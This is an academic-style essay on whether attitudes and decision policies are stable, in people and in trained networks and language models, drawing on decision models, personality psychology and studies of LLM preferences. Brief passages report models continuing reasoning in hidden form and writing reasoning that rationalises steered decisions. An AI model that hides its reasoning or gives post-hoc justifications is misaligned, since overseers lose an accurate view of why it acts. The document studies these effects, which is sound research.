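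Juliet's declarations and her reactions have both lasted for years, so duration doesn't settle her case. Going by the table, she may have a standing egalitarian attitude and a standing policy that treats people unequally. In the drift-diffusion model, the extra evidence she requires could reflect a higher bound for one group or a starting point further from a favourable verdict. Her surprise at good work suggests that she expected less, which favours the starting-point explanation. Schwitzgebel's description fits the same behaviour, but it counts these reactions as part of what determines whether she has the egalitarian belief at all.

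Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Ben, reads an email saying that his usual bridge will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he will have to take another route. The next morning he drives to the closed bridge, remembers the email when he sees it, and makes the same mistake the following day. His sincere judgment about the bridge has too little effect on his driving.

Ben's habit does not fit in the table. It lasts, but he has no intention of using a closed bridge, so it isn't a policy in Bratman's sense, and it hardly seems to be a stance on anything. *Habitual agency* (Owens, 2017) treats habitual action as an important exception to the idea that acting freely means acting on our view of what we ought to do. A researcher who inferred a policy from Ben's driving would misread his intentions but still predict tomorrow's route correctly. A reminder at the right junction would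 probably be enough to change his route. Juliet may already know about her bias and be trying to correct it, yet her first impressions stay much the same.

### Do attitudes cause choices?

How policies and attitudes lead to choices is disputed. On the standard view in philosophy of psychology, as Burnston describes it in *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, a practical reasoning system uses a person's beliefs and desires to produce an intention, such as to drive to the airport. The motor system then works out the movements. The intention comes before the action and determines it. If this view is correct, an action is good evidence of an intention, and the intention is evidence of the attitudes that led to it.

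Burnston sees two problems with this view. First, if the reasoning system passed an intention to the motor system at some point, researchers should be able to find that point, but they have instead found abstract decision-related activity in many parts of the brain and at many times before an action. Second, intentions leave out too many details. An intention to grasp the ice cream does not specify the grip, or whether the ice cream is in a cone or a bowl, so something else must determine these.

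On the alternative view, which Burnston favours, several possible actions are active at once in the perceptual and motor systems, and they compete until one crosses a threshold. If there is a jug of water and a bag of almonds on the table, thirst strengthens the option of drinking and hunger strengthens the option of eating. The person doesn't first have to form a belief about the water, compare it with a desire and arrive at an intention. Explicit thoughts and plans bias the competition but don't determine its result.

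Burnston cites an experiment in which Gallivan and colleagues had people start reaching before they knew which of several targets was the right one. Their hands set off towards the average position of the targets, which suggests that they were preparing several reaches in parallel. This is only weak evidence against a separate reasoning system, because such a system might also have kept several reaches ready until there was a basis for choosing one.

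In an experiment by Krajbich and Rangel, participants chose between three foods. They kept looking back and forth among all three until just before the choice, but gradually spent more time looking at the one they would pick. The options seem to have been competing until shortly before the choice. But these were quick choices between snacks, and it is less clear how well the model explains a choice that someone has planned for months.

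If the competition view is right, the same attitude can lead to different choices. A customer who slightly prefers tea will sometimes order coffee even though her preference hasn't changed. Burnston describes someone who can't decide between the two while the queue behind her grows restless. The pressure lowers her threshold for choosing, and she takes whichever option she has in mind. She may later explain that she wanted less caffeine, but that desire need not have caused the choice. Her preference and her threshold are separate parts of the process, much as the evidence and the bound are in the drift-diffusion model. An observer can't infer either from a single order.

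The two views also explain willpower differently. On the standard view, if the diner intends to have one glass but drinks two, something must have changed or bypassed her intention. Burnston mentions Gary Watson's suggestion that higher-order states, such as a desire about which desires to act on, may simply compete with other desires. If her policy works like that, a strong enough desire will sometimes override it without changing it.

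Niker and colleagues make a similar proposal about values and beliefs. They think recurring patterns of activity in the prefrontal cortex probably represent these attitudes and guide decisions by biasing activity in other parts of the brain, though they admit that a precise account may be many years away. They also distinguish the effect of new information on a current decision from its effect on a standing belief. In their example, an astronaut who believes that the moon is made of cheese packs crackers for the trip. When she lands on rock, she leaves the crackers in the spacecraft, and she also revises her belief, so she packs none next time. An observer who sees her leave the crackers behind can tell that the evidence affected this decision, but would have to see what she packs for the next trip to tell whether it changed her standing belief.

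### The dispositionalists' reply

Both of these views appeal to states inside a person that help produce choices. Dispositionalists deny that a standing attitude has to be such a state. Gilbert Ryle held that to believe the ice is dangerously thin is to be ready to say so, skate warily, imagine disasters and warn other skaters. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. Neither account requires any particular internal structure.

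The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this plausible with the example of Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Even if we knew almost nothing about what was inside his head, it would seem natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. According to the entry, Ryle did not think a disposition causes the behaviour that manifests it. If he was right, saying that the bank manager distrusts restaurants describes what she is prone to do, not a separate thing inside her that makes her refuse.

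Critics reply that behaviour doesn't always show what a person believes. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. In 1937, a citizen of Moscow might have thought Stalin's purges were wrong and never shown it. Many dispositionalists now include private dispositions, such as tendencies to feel disapproval or say something silently to oneself. This makes their theory more plausible, but it also means an observer who records only choices will miss part of the attitude. Moore and Botterill (2023) reject Schwitzgebel's version of the theory in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. They take his main argument for it to be the way it treats in-between cases like Juliet's.

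Strict dispositionalism holds that a belief is a pattern of dispositions. A single thought may manifest that pattern, but it isn't the pattern itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that occurrent belief may be impossible on this view. The manager who thinks for an hour that the late applicant's plan is careless has made a judgment, but she may not have acquired a belief, even a short-lived one.

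The distinction between an attitude and a policy may also become a matter of description. Suppose the manager regularly asks restaurants for twice as much proof as other businesses. One colleague says the manager believes restaurants are risky, and another says the manager has a policy of asking them for more proof. If both states are only patterns of dispositions, and the colleagues have the same pattern in mind, they don't disagree.

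The two colleagues may still expect different things of her. Suppose someone shows her convincing figures that restaurants in her town repay their loans as reliably as shops do. If she asked restaurants for extra proof because she believed they were riskier, she should now ask for less. If she was following a rule from head office, she could accept the figures and keep asking for the extra proof. Dispositionalists can accept this difference, because a readiness to respond to the figures is itself a disposition, so the two colleagues were describing different patterns. But if she relaxed her demands for cafés and kept them for bars, neither colleague would be quite right, and it would be more accurate to list what she asks of each kind of business.

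## Where a policy can reside in a trained network

Chalmers places a network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its standing attitudes in its weights, though he does so only in two parentheses, without arguing for it. This distinction is still a natural place to start, because weights, unlike activations, outlast any single run.

An experiment by Meng and colleagues, described by Chalmers, gives some support to the claim about weights. The researchers found a middle layer that was especially important when a language model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After they retrained this layer, the model answered "Rome" and advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not name the Eiffel Tower when completing "Rome has a tower called". The new weights had an effect that lasted from run to run and changed several answers, but a person who believed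 the tower was in Rome could presumably complete both sentences.

For decision policies, the equivalent proposal is that the weights hold the bound and the activations hold the running total.

### A network that watches dots

In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the random-dot task. At each step, a network received the last four frames of a small video and chose left, right or wait. A first layer of 64 units processed the motion and fed a recurrent layer of 128 units, whose activity at one step was part of its input at the next. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the researchers froze the weights. They also set the recurrent units to zero at the start of every trial, so these units carried nothing over from the previous trial.

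Each recurrent unit stores a number and updates it at every step:

new state = f × old state + i × g

Here g depends on the latest input, and f and i are gates with values between 0 and 1. If both gates stay at 1, the unit adds up its inputs, like the decision variable in the drift-diffusion model. If f is 0.9, the unit keeps 35% of what it held ten steps earlier, so recent motion counts for more. The weights determine how the gates respond to the input, and the stored number is an activation.

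The trained networks resembled the monkeys' brains in several ways. About three-quarters of the first-layer units followed the motion from moment to moment, like neurons in MT. A similar share of the recurrent units built up faster when the motion was stronger, like neurons in LIP. Some of these units seemed to reach a threshold just before the response, and the threshold appeared to fall during the trial.

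Wispinski and colleagues also trained a decoder to read the network's leaning from its recurrent activity. The leaning sometimes switched sides before the response, more often when the motion was weak. These switches were more likely to correct a mistake than to cause one. The weights stayed the same throughout, so the network reversed its leaning without changing its policy.

The networks' caution depended on the discount rate used in training, which is the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each step of delay. A reward 30 steps away is worth 74% of an immediate one at a rate of 0.99 and 97% at a rate of 0.999, so a higher rate gives less reason to hurry. Networks trained with higher rates were slower and more accurate. The discount rate affects the finished network's caution only through the weights that training produced. The rate itself is not stored in the network, so changing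 it after training would do nothing.

This fits the proposal well, but Wispinski and colleagues also trained networks with an ordinary layer in place of the recurrent one, so they couldn't keep a running total. Their speed and accuracy still varied with the strength of the motion, much as they did in the recurrent networks. Their internal activity changed only on the last step before they responded, which suggests that a single extreme sample of motion triggered the response. These networks also had a policy, since something determined how extreme the sample had to be. The weights can therefore hold a threshold even when the activations don't accumulate evidence.

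### Settings that come from the input

An input can also set how cautious a network is. In *Task-Parametrized Dynamics*, Jarne, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks of 100 units to sum a noisy signal and report the sign of the total. In one version, the size of a cue at the start of the trial indicates how long the network should keep summing. The cue sets a waiting time rather than a bound, but it also trades speed for accuracy. In the drift-diffusion model with v = s = 1 and no bounds, an observer will be right 84% of the time when answering after one second and 92% of the time after two.

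This network's weights hold a rule that connects cues to waiting times, not a single waiting time. The activations have to preserve the cue's effect until the network responds. If someone always gave the same cue, the network would seem to have one fixed waiting time.

The waiting time also has no obvious location inside the network. Jarne and colleagues found that networks trained on the same simple delay task kept time in different ways, some using the number of cycles of an oscillation and others using activity that gradually rose or decayed. Removing a single unit usually disrupted the output badly, so no small group of units was responsible for timing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that there is no uniquely correct way to divide a network into parts, and that the best division depends on what researchers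 want to explain. "The policy is in the weights" therefore makes more sense as a claim about what must stay the same for the policy to persist, and it need not imply that anyone could point to the policy.

A conditional policy makes the role of the input clearer. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes a 100-unit network for a task from Mante and colleagues, in which monkeys judged either the motion or the colour of a patch of dots, depending on a cue. The network has one input for motion, one for colour and two for context, only one of which is on at a time. If the motion input is positive and the colour input is negative, the output should settle at +1 in the motion context and −1 in the colour context. The same weights produce both behaviours, and the rule for choosing between them never changes, but someone who tested only the motion context would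 wrongly conclude that the network ignores colour.

Some decision thresholds are in how researchers read a network's outputs, not in its weights or activations. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* treated a network as having decided once its two outputs differed by an amount the researchers had chosen. With the threshold below 0.2, the network had often "decided" before it received any input. Above 0.25, it often failed to decide. The network was the same in both cases, so the apparent haste or indecision came from the threshold. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) also uses a bound chosen by researchers, ±5, but builds it into the task used to train the network. Such a bound can become part of the network if training rewards the network for respecting it.

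### When a reasoning model commits

Reasoning language models write a long text before they answer, so researchers can check at many points what the answer would be. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the text after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its answer and confidence. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science problems, and kept only cases in which the reasoning had helped.

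Confidence usually jumped instead of rising gradually. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, the largest increase after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary. Its position depended mainly on the model family. Google's gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning, compared with 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b.

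Before the boundary, a model would sometimes settle on a different answer with fairly high confidence and later drop it. gpt-oss-20b often repeated these temporary answers when it worked through the same problem twice. In the median pair of runs, 71% of all the temporary answers appeared in both. A leaning can thus last for only a few sentences and still return whenever the model works on that problem, so seeing it in many runs doesn't show that it lasted to the end of any of them.

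After the boundary, models often kept expressing doubts and checking their work, but this had little effect on the answer, perhaps simply because the sentences they wrote added nothing new. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the clicks gave the rats new evidence from outside, yet clicks after the moment of commitment did not affect their choices.

A second test comes closer to the rat experiment. Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems and then made it answer:

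| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, early numbers altered | Answer unchanged, late numbers altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

"Early" and "late" mean before and after the commitment boundary. The early reasoning clearly mattered more. Still, heavy changes to the late reasoning altered more than a quarter of the answers, so the commitment was weaker than the rats' appeared to be. The comparison also makes changes to the late reasoning look less disruptive, because those runs kept the original early text, while the runs with altered early text had no later text that might have corrected the errors.

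Other researchers have found signs of a decision much earlier. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe to predict whether a model would call a tool, such as an external program. In some cases, the probe could predict this before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the activations reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the model then often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision.

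This need not conflict with the later boundary. Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model answered correctly without reasoning, which removed many of the cases where early commitment was most likely. A model may also decide quickly whether to use a tool but need several steps to solve an equation.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, could predict from a model's activations after only a few tokens whether it would eventually answer correctly. But a model can be almost certain to get an easy sum right before it favours any particular number. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) therefore separates whether the model will be right from when its preference among the possible answers becomes stable, and only the second measures commitment.

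### What makes it stop

A model may keep writing long after it has reached its answer. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In the median run, an estimate of the model's confidence levelled off after about 1,650 tokens, but the reasoning continued to about 3,700. The extra reasoning replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 21% of problems and did the reverse on only 5%.

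These figures don't necessarily contradict the finding by Scalena and colleagues that late reasoning rarely matters, because they locate the boundary by the model's final answer. If a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it, Scalena and colleagues count the right answer as temporary and place the boundary later.

Jayabahu and Adeleke then tried to control when the model stopped reasoning. They subtracted its average activations before its answer had settled from its average activations afterward, and used the difference as a steering direction. A small push in this direction at one layer shortened the reasoning by 31%, though accuracy fell from 72% to about 56%. A push of the same size along a direction related to confidence in a guessing game had no effect on length.

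Next, they used only 24 problems to train the earlier layers to produce the steered activations without steering, starting from the point where the model could already give the correct answer. On five new sets of problems, the retrained model wrote about 24% less reasoning with roughly the same accuracy, and it cut more where more of the reasoning was unnecessary. An earlier stop can therefore come either from changing the activations in every run or from changing the weights. The two models can behave alike while the steering is on, but only the retrained model keeps stopping early once it is turned off.

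*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) uses a stopping rule outside the network. The model reasons in lists of numbers instead of words, and a program ends the reasoning when the similarity between the latest list and the one that represents the end of thinking reaches a threshold chosen by the designers. In their preliminary checks, the similarity usually stayed below 0.2 and then rose sharply near the end, so moderate changes to the threshold made little difference. Although the program sets the threshold, how long the model deliberates depends mostly on what makes the similarity jump, which happens inside the network.

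### Lasting changes without new weights

If weights held all of a network's policies, freezing them would keep its policies the same throughout a conversation. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, found otherwise. They showed seven fairly small language models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. For example, a series of 40 letters might contain 22 of one and 18 of the other. The best method is to keep a running difference, which gives every letter equal influence. The researchers estimated the actual influence of each letter by fitting

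preference = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

where each x is +1 for one target letter and −1 for the other, and each w is the influence of that position in the series.

When the models answered directly, the last few letters influenced the answer much more than those in the middle, and performance was close to guessing. When the models reasoned first, all the positions had nearly equal influence. In their reasoning, they typically went back over the letters and wrote down counts, which they then used in the final answer. The running total seems to have been held mostly in the written text, whereas the recurrent network that watched dots held it in its activations.

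In a second experiment, the models played ten games in one conversation, without reasoning, and learned after each game whether they had been right. Despite this feedback, they got worse, gave even more influence to the latest letters, and became more confident. The weights stayed the same throughout, so it was the record of earlier games in the context that changed how much each piece of evidence counted, and therefore the models' decision policy.

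A network with frozen weights could also learn something useful in this way. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* deals with a task in which one of two options is rewarded more often, until the two swap at a random moment. Suppose the better option is rewarded 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. One unrewarded choice of the favoured option is weak evidence of a swap, but three in a row multiply the odds of a swap by (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13. To do well, a recurrent network with frozen weights would have to carry a record of recent results in its activations between trials. Its weights would hold the rule for when to switch, and it might prefer the left option for 50 trials without anything in those weights favouring left.

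Examples in a prompt can also supply a policy. If the payment network's context begins with six cases of a person holding every payment above £1,000 and releasing the rest, the network may apply the same rule to the next payment. The weights let the network pick up such a rule, but the rule comes from the examples and is lost when they are removed.

These cases don't fit Chalmers's mapping well. He describes standing attitudes as typically inactive but able to become active. Suppose the payment network answers a question about opening hours halfway through the conversation and then goes back to holding large payments. The £1,000 rule was inactive during that question and became active again afterwards, so within the conversation it behaved like a standing state, even though it depended on the context and on activations computed from it. The mapping works better if "standing" means lasting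 from one run to the next with nothing carried over in the context.

Even that version has an exception, because someone can save the rule outside the network. Suppose a program inserts a note at the start of every run saying that a person must check any payment above £1,000. The same behaviour then appears in each run, although no run has access to the last and the weights contain nothing about £1,000. An agent that writes its own notes can also make a passing attitude last. If it decides on thin evidence that a customer is careless and saves that opinion, every later run will start with it. The survey about a bridge charge similarly left the person interviewed with a lasting view.

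An instruction doesn't always produce the policy it describes. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) concludes that answering without reasoning is a separate ability, which a model doesn't acquire simply by being told not to think. A model may leave its reasoning out of the visible text but continue it in a hidden form. Similarly, finding the £1,000 note in the payment network's context shows what somebody wanted the network to do, but not whether the network does it.

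### A working definition of stability

Since a policy can depend on weights, context, a saved note or a surrounding program, asking whether it is stable without saying what may change has no clear answer. The following definition makes the conditions explicit:

A decision policy is stable over a stated range of contexts, set of disturbances and span of time if its decision parameters, or the rule for setting them, stay the same throughout.

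The decision parameters are quantities such as how much evidence is required and how much influence each kind has. The range of contexts is the set of situations the policy should cover, such as all transfers between businesses. Disturbances are changes that should make no difference, such as a new wording, an unlucky randomly sampled word, or a customer who insists that the matter is urgent. They correspond to the noise, emotion and lack of sleep that a doctor's non-volatile policies should withstand. The same parameters can produce different choices, because the evidence can differ or be noisy.

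The phrase "or the same rule for setting them" allows for conditional policies. The network that judges motion in one context and colour in another has a stable policy across both, even though colour has almost no influence on its decisions in the first context and almost completely determines them in the second.

For a network with frozen weights, time is better measured in runs or tokens than in days, because an idle network doesn't change. Other networks keep learning. In the model described in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, activity builds up to a threshold within each trial, and feedback then changes the weights slightly, so they are constant for only one trial at a time. The model's policy might still be almost constant over 20 trials but very different after 2,000.

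Suppose the owners of the payment network test the £1,000 rule. Without the note, the network releases most large payments. With the note, it follows the rule for the first 30 payments of a conversation, then starts releasing large payments from customers who say they are in a hurry. The owners also run it as an agent that starts a new conversation every 20 payments and reads the note each time.

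| What the owners test | Range and span | Is the £1,000 rule stable? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | All payments, with no note | No |
| One conversation | 50 payments after a single reading of the note | No, it fails after the first 30 |
| The agent with its memory | A year of conversations of 20 payments each | Yes, as long as the note stays the same |

All three answers are correct, and they concern the same weights. The owners can't infer from a good year that the network itself is cautious about large sums, since a competitor who copied the weights but not the note would get a network without the rule. Customers can still rely on the agent's caution if the note is always there, so its dependence on the note is no reason to dismiss it.

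A model's way of weighing evidence can also change within a conversation while following a rule that is stable across conversations. In Xue and colleagues' ten games, the latest letters gained influence as the conversation went on, so the models didn't weigh evidence the same way in the last game as in the first. But if a model drifts in the same way every time it starts the ten games afresh, the rule "rely more on recent letters as more games build up" is stable across conversations and belongs to the weights. A researcher who tested only the first game in each conversation would miss the drift, and one who pooled all ten might mistake it for noise.

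### Rules that would fit anything

The definition seems too broad. If a rule for setting the parameters can count as a policy, any behaviour will fit some rule. An erratic network that holds the first payment, releases the next two and holds the fourth is following the rule "hold, release, release, hold". A network with frozen weights always follows the rule "do whatever these weights produce", so by this definition every such network has a perfectly stable policy.

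Chalmers notes that theories which identify what a state represents by how a system uses it often leave several interpretations open. Similarly, the payment network's past choices will always be compatible with many rules, so picking one requires explaining why it is better than the others.

It is reasonable to require that the rule be simpler than the list of cases it covers and that it predict new ones. Counting the bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to state the rule gives a fairly precise measure of its simplicity. Suppose the network decides whether to hold each of 100 payments, and holds about half. Listing the decisions takes 100 bits. A rule that holds every payment above some sum, with 1,000 possible sums, takes about 10. If the rule is wrong about five payments, stating the number of exceptions and identifying them takes about 33 more bits. The total of 43 is much shorter than the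 list. With 30 exceptions, the total is about 101 bits, so the rule is no shorter than the list.

This count depends on the vocabulary. Someone could invent the word "zorp" for exactly those payments that the network held and then state the rule in three words, "hold zorp payments". The second half of the requirement rules out this trick, because "zorp" can't be used to predict the next payment unless it has a meaning beyond the 100 old cases. The rule about sums can be used to predict new payments, and if it gets 48 of the next 50 right, it has passed a test that it could easily have failed.

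The rule "do whatever the weights produce" gives an answer for each new payment, but only by running the network. Written out in full, it is as long as the list of weights. It would be equally true of a cautious network, a reckless one and one whose choices followed no pattern, so the owners can't use it to learn which kind they have.

A rule can pass both tests and still be strange, because the requirement only excludes rules that someone has fitted to the cases after the fact. Training might produce a network that requires twice as much evidence whenever a customer's name begins with M. That rule is short, and the owners could check it on new customers. If it held up, the network would have a stable decision policy, though a bad one.

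Simplicity and predictive success both come in degrees, so some cases will be borderline. A rule with 25 exceptions in 100 would still save a few bits, but an owner would be unwise to rely on it for the next large payment.

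## What repeated behaviour can show

The payment network's owners can run it as often as they like, so they can check how stable its caution is without examining its weights or activations. They need to count the holds and find out what the variation depends on. Psychologists have a method for dividing up the variation in people's test results, but it must be adapted for a network.

### Trait, occasion, method and error

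Latent state-trait theory, which the psychologist Rolf Steyer and his colleagues developed, treats a person's score on a test as a sum:

score = trait + occasion + method + error

Suppose people do several decision tasks in two sessions, and a researcher estimates each person's bound from each task. The trait part of these estimates is what a person shows in every task and both sessions. The occasion part shifts all of a person's estimates in one session, as a bad night's sleep might. The method part is specific to one task but appears in both sessions, for example if someone is always careful with letters and careless with lights. Any variation that these three parts don't explain is error.

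If the four parts are unrelated, their variances across people add up to the variance of the scores, so each part accounts for a share of the total. Consistency is the trait's share, occasion specificity is the occasion's share, and method specificity is the method's share. The reliability of the score is the sum of these three shares.

A simpler measure, the intraclass correlation, gives the share of variance that comes from stable differences between people. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), it is typically between 0.20 and 0.40 for people's moment-to-moment expression of the main personality traits. People with stable personalities therefore still vary a great deal, so it would be unfair to expect a network never to vary.

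Schubert, Frischkorn and colleagues (2016), in *Trait Characteristics of Diffusion Model Parameters*, applied the theory to the drift-diffusion model. Their participants took seven tests in two sessions about eight months apart. The tests came from three reaction-time tasks: responding to one of several signals, searching a memorised list, and matching letters. Averaging the correlations that the researchers report for the bound gives a rough division into parts:

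| Results compared | Average correlation | What the results share |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks, different sessions | 0.28 | Trait |
| Different tasks, same session | 0.30 | Trait and occasion |
| Same test, different sessions | 0.40 | Trait and method |

By subtraction, the trait accounts for about 28% of the variance in the bound, the occasion for 2%, the method for 12% and error for the remaining 58%. In the researchers' own fitted model, the trait explains on average about 32% of the variance in the bound and 44% of the variance in the drift rate. The figure for the bound ranges from 6% to 64% depending on the test.

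In the fitted model, occasion specificity is exactly zero for every parameter, test and session. It is unlikely that 42 estimates would all come out at zero, so the model probably had no occasion component. The correlations suggest that this makes little difference to the bound, since results from different tasks were hardly more alike within a session than across eight months. When Schubert and colleagues analysed each task separately, however, they found an occasion share of 14–16% for one parameter in the task with signals, the time people need to see the signal and move.

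Even so, people's caution may have varied a lot. The bound had an average reliability of only 42%, and the remaining 58% includes more than imprecise measurement. Losing patience for ten minutes would have affected only one or two of the tests in a session. Under the theory, most of that change would count as error, because an occasion effect has to appear in different tasks.

A high correlation between sessions can also hide a change of policy. Suppose three people have bounds of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, and practice lowers each bound by 0.3. The bounds still correlate perfectly between the two sessions, although everyone now requires less evidence. *Stability and Change in Diffusion Model Parameters over Two Years* (2021) found a similar pattern in a study that began with 382 people and tested them four times on sorting words into categories. The participants' bounds stayed in largely the same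 order, but the average bound changed, apparently because of practice.

### A population of one

The theory measures differences between people. If 100 people all had the same bound in every task for their whole lives, trait variance and consistency would both be zero, even though their policies would be perfectly stable. Testing 100 copies of the payment network would produce the same result.

Researchers can get a population by comparing different networks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested how well safety scores for five models would carry over to other benchmarks and other scaffolds, the programs that surround a model and manage its work. The result was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with only five models, the uncertainty ranged from 0 to 0.88. About 59% of the variance came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and relatively badly on another. Even a more precise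 figure would describe only how the models rank against each other, and that ranking can change while a network's policy stays the same.

Another test has one network play many characters. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) examined whether simulated characters kept the same rank order on personal values when the topic of conversation changed. In every model tested, the characters were less stable than people. This test measures how well a network keeps its characters apart, but a network could do that perfectly and still have no stable values when it isn't playing a character.

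For a single network, it makes more sense to replace differences between people with differences between contexts, between fresh conversations in the same context, and between repeated decisions in the same conversation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly keeps the model fixed and divides the variance of its outputs among items, prompt wordings and repetitions. The wordings must all mean the same thing, since otherwise a sensible response to a different question would count as instability.

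### Three networks that hold 80% of payments

Network A holds each payment with probability 0.8, regardless of the context or its earlier decisions. Network B always holds the payment in eight of ten starting contexts and never in the other two. Network C holds either every payment in a conversation or none of them. Which it does is set when the conversation starts, with an 80% chance of holding them all.

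If a hold counts as 1 and a release as 0, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all three networks. It comes from a different place in each:

| Network | Between contexts | Between conversations in the same context | Within a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

Suppose the owners test each of the ten contexts 50 times, starting a new conversation for every decision. A's rate of holding will differ slightly between contexts by chance, with an expected variance of 0.16/50, or 0.0032. B's rates will be 1 in eight contexts and 0 in two, so their variance will be 0.16, which is 50 times as large. But C will look just like A, because each new conversation has an 80% chance of caution.

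If the owners instead make all 50 decisions for each context in a single conversation, C's rate will be either 1 or 0 in every context, like B's. To separate B from C, they have to repeat each context in a fresh conversation. B will do the same as before, whereas C has a 32% chance of doing the opposite. With two conversations in each of the ten contexts, the chance that C does the same thing both times in all ten is only 2%.

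A test that separates all three networks needs several contexts, several conversations in each context, and several decisions in each conversation. Five conversations of ten decisions each would again give the owners 50 decisions per context. But C's rates would vary between contexts by about 0.032, ten times what the owners would expect from 50 independent decisions. Decisions in the same conversation are related, and an owner who treated them as independent would wrongly conclude that C responds to the context. The owners have to compare the differences between contexts with the differences between conversations in the same context.

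A network could easily behave like C, for example by making its first decision at random and then following that precedent, since the first decision is part of the context for the next one. The weights would then encode a tendency to be consistent, while the caution itself would last only for that conversation. Real networks may also switch partway through a conversation, and these totals don't record the order of the decisions.

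A's caution is the same everywhere, but each decision is uncertain. B's rate of holding varies most between contexts, yet anyone who knows the context can predict its decision perfectly. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) expresses this possibility in a formula for behaviour:

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

Here τ is a stable level, s(X) is the response to the situation X, and ε is noise. The response can be as stable as the level. If B releases payments only to suppliers its owners have used for years, it has a sensible conditional policy. If the two contexts in which it releases payments differ from the others only in punctuation, its policy is not stable under a change that should not matter. The variance between contexts is 0.16 in both cases, so the owners have to look at which contexts differ.

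### Coherent preferences and changeable answers

Two papers from 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether language models have stable preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) required 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders, sampled several answers and pooled them.

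They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. The researchers also gave each outcome a utility that varies along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

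P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. This model predicted the choices of larger models increasingly well.

A preference can be coherent in this sense even if individual answers vary. The formula allows for a model that chooses x over y only 80% of the time, as a network like A might. Pooling also hides the effect of order. A model that always picked whichever option came first would choose x half the time, and the researchers would record it as indifferent.

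Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, measured the kind of variation that pooling removes. They asked five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format. The answer options ran either from "very important" to "not at all important" or the other way round, and the model had to reply either with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries in the surveys, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs, so random sampling explains little of the movement.

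They also asked models to compare job applicants' cover letters that differed in tone. Requiring the model to explain its rating had a large effect for letters that stressed long-term or short-term goals (effect size 0.77), but very little for letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy (0.015). A model can therefore be stable on one subject and unstable on another.

Both sets of results are possible for the same model. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) gives a way to see this, by separating preferences that hold across question formats from those that depend on the format. Suppose that, for one model, the lasting differences between outcomes have a variance of 1, the differences that depend on the format have a variance of 2, and random variation adds 1. If researchers use n formats and ask k times in each, the reliability of the average preferences is

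1 / (1 + 2/n + 1/(nk))

Asking a question once in one format gives a reliability of 0.25. Asking it 50 times in the same format raises this to only 0.33, whereas averaging over five repetitions in each of ten formats gives 0.82, even though format accounts for twice as much variance as lasting preferences. Repeating a question many times in one format mostly gives a precise measurement of how the model responds to that format.

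The papers disagree about how far the preferences extend beyond forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries. It rated them unequally when it had to favour one country, but answered "no preference" in every comparison when that option was available. They conclude that such preferences are largely a product of how researchers ask.

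I think this result weakens the claim of a deep bias without refuting it. People who call two brands of coffee equally good may still nearly always take the same one if they have to choose. When there is a neutral option, the model picks a side only if its leaning is strong enough, and GPT-4o might have a consistent leaning that is too weak for that. Its training might also have taught it to answer that all lives are equal, whatever it would choose if forced to.

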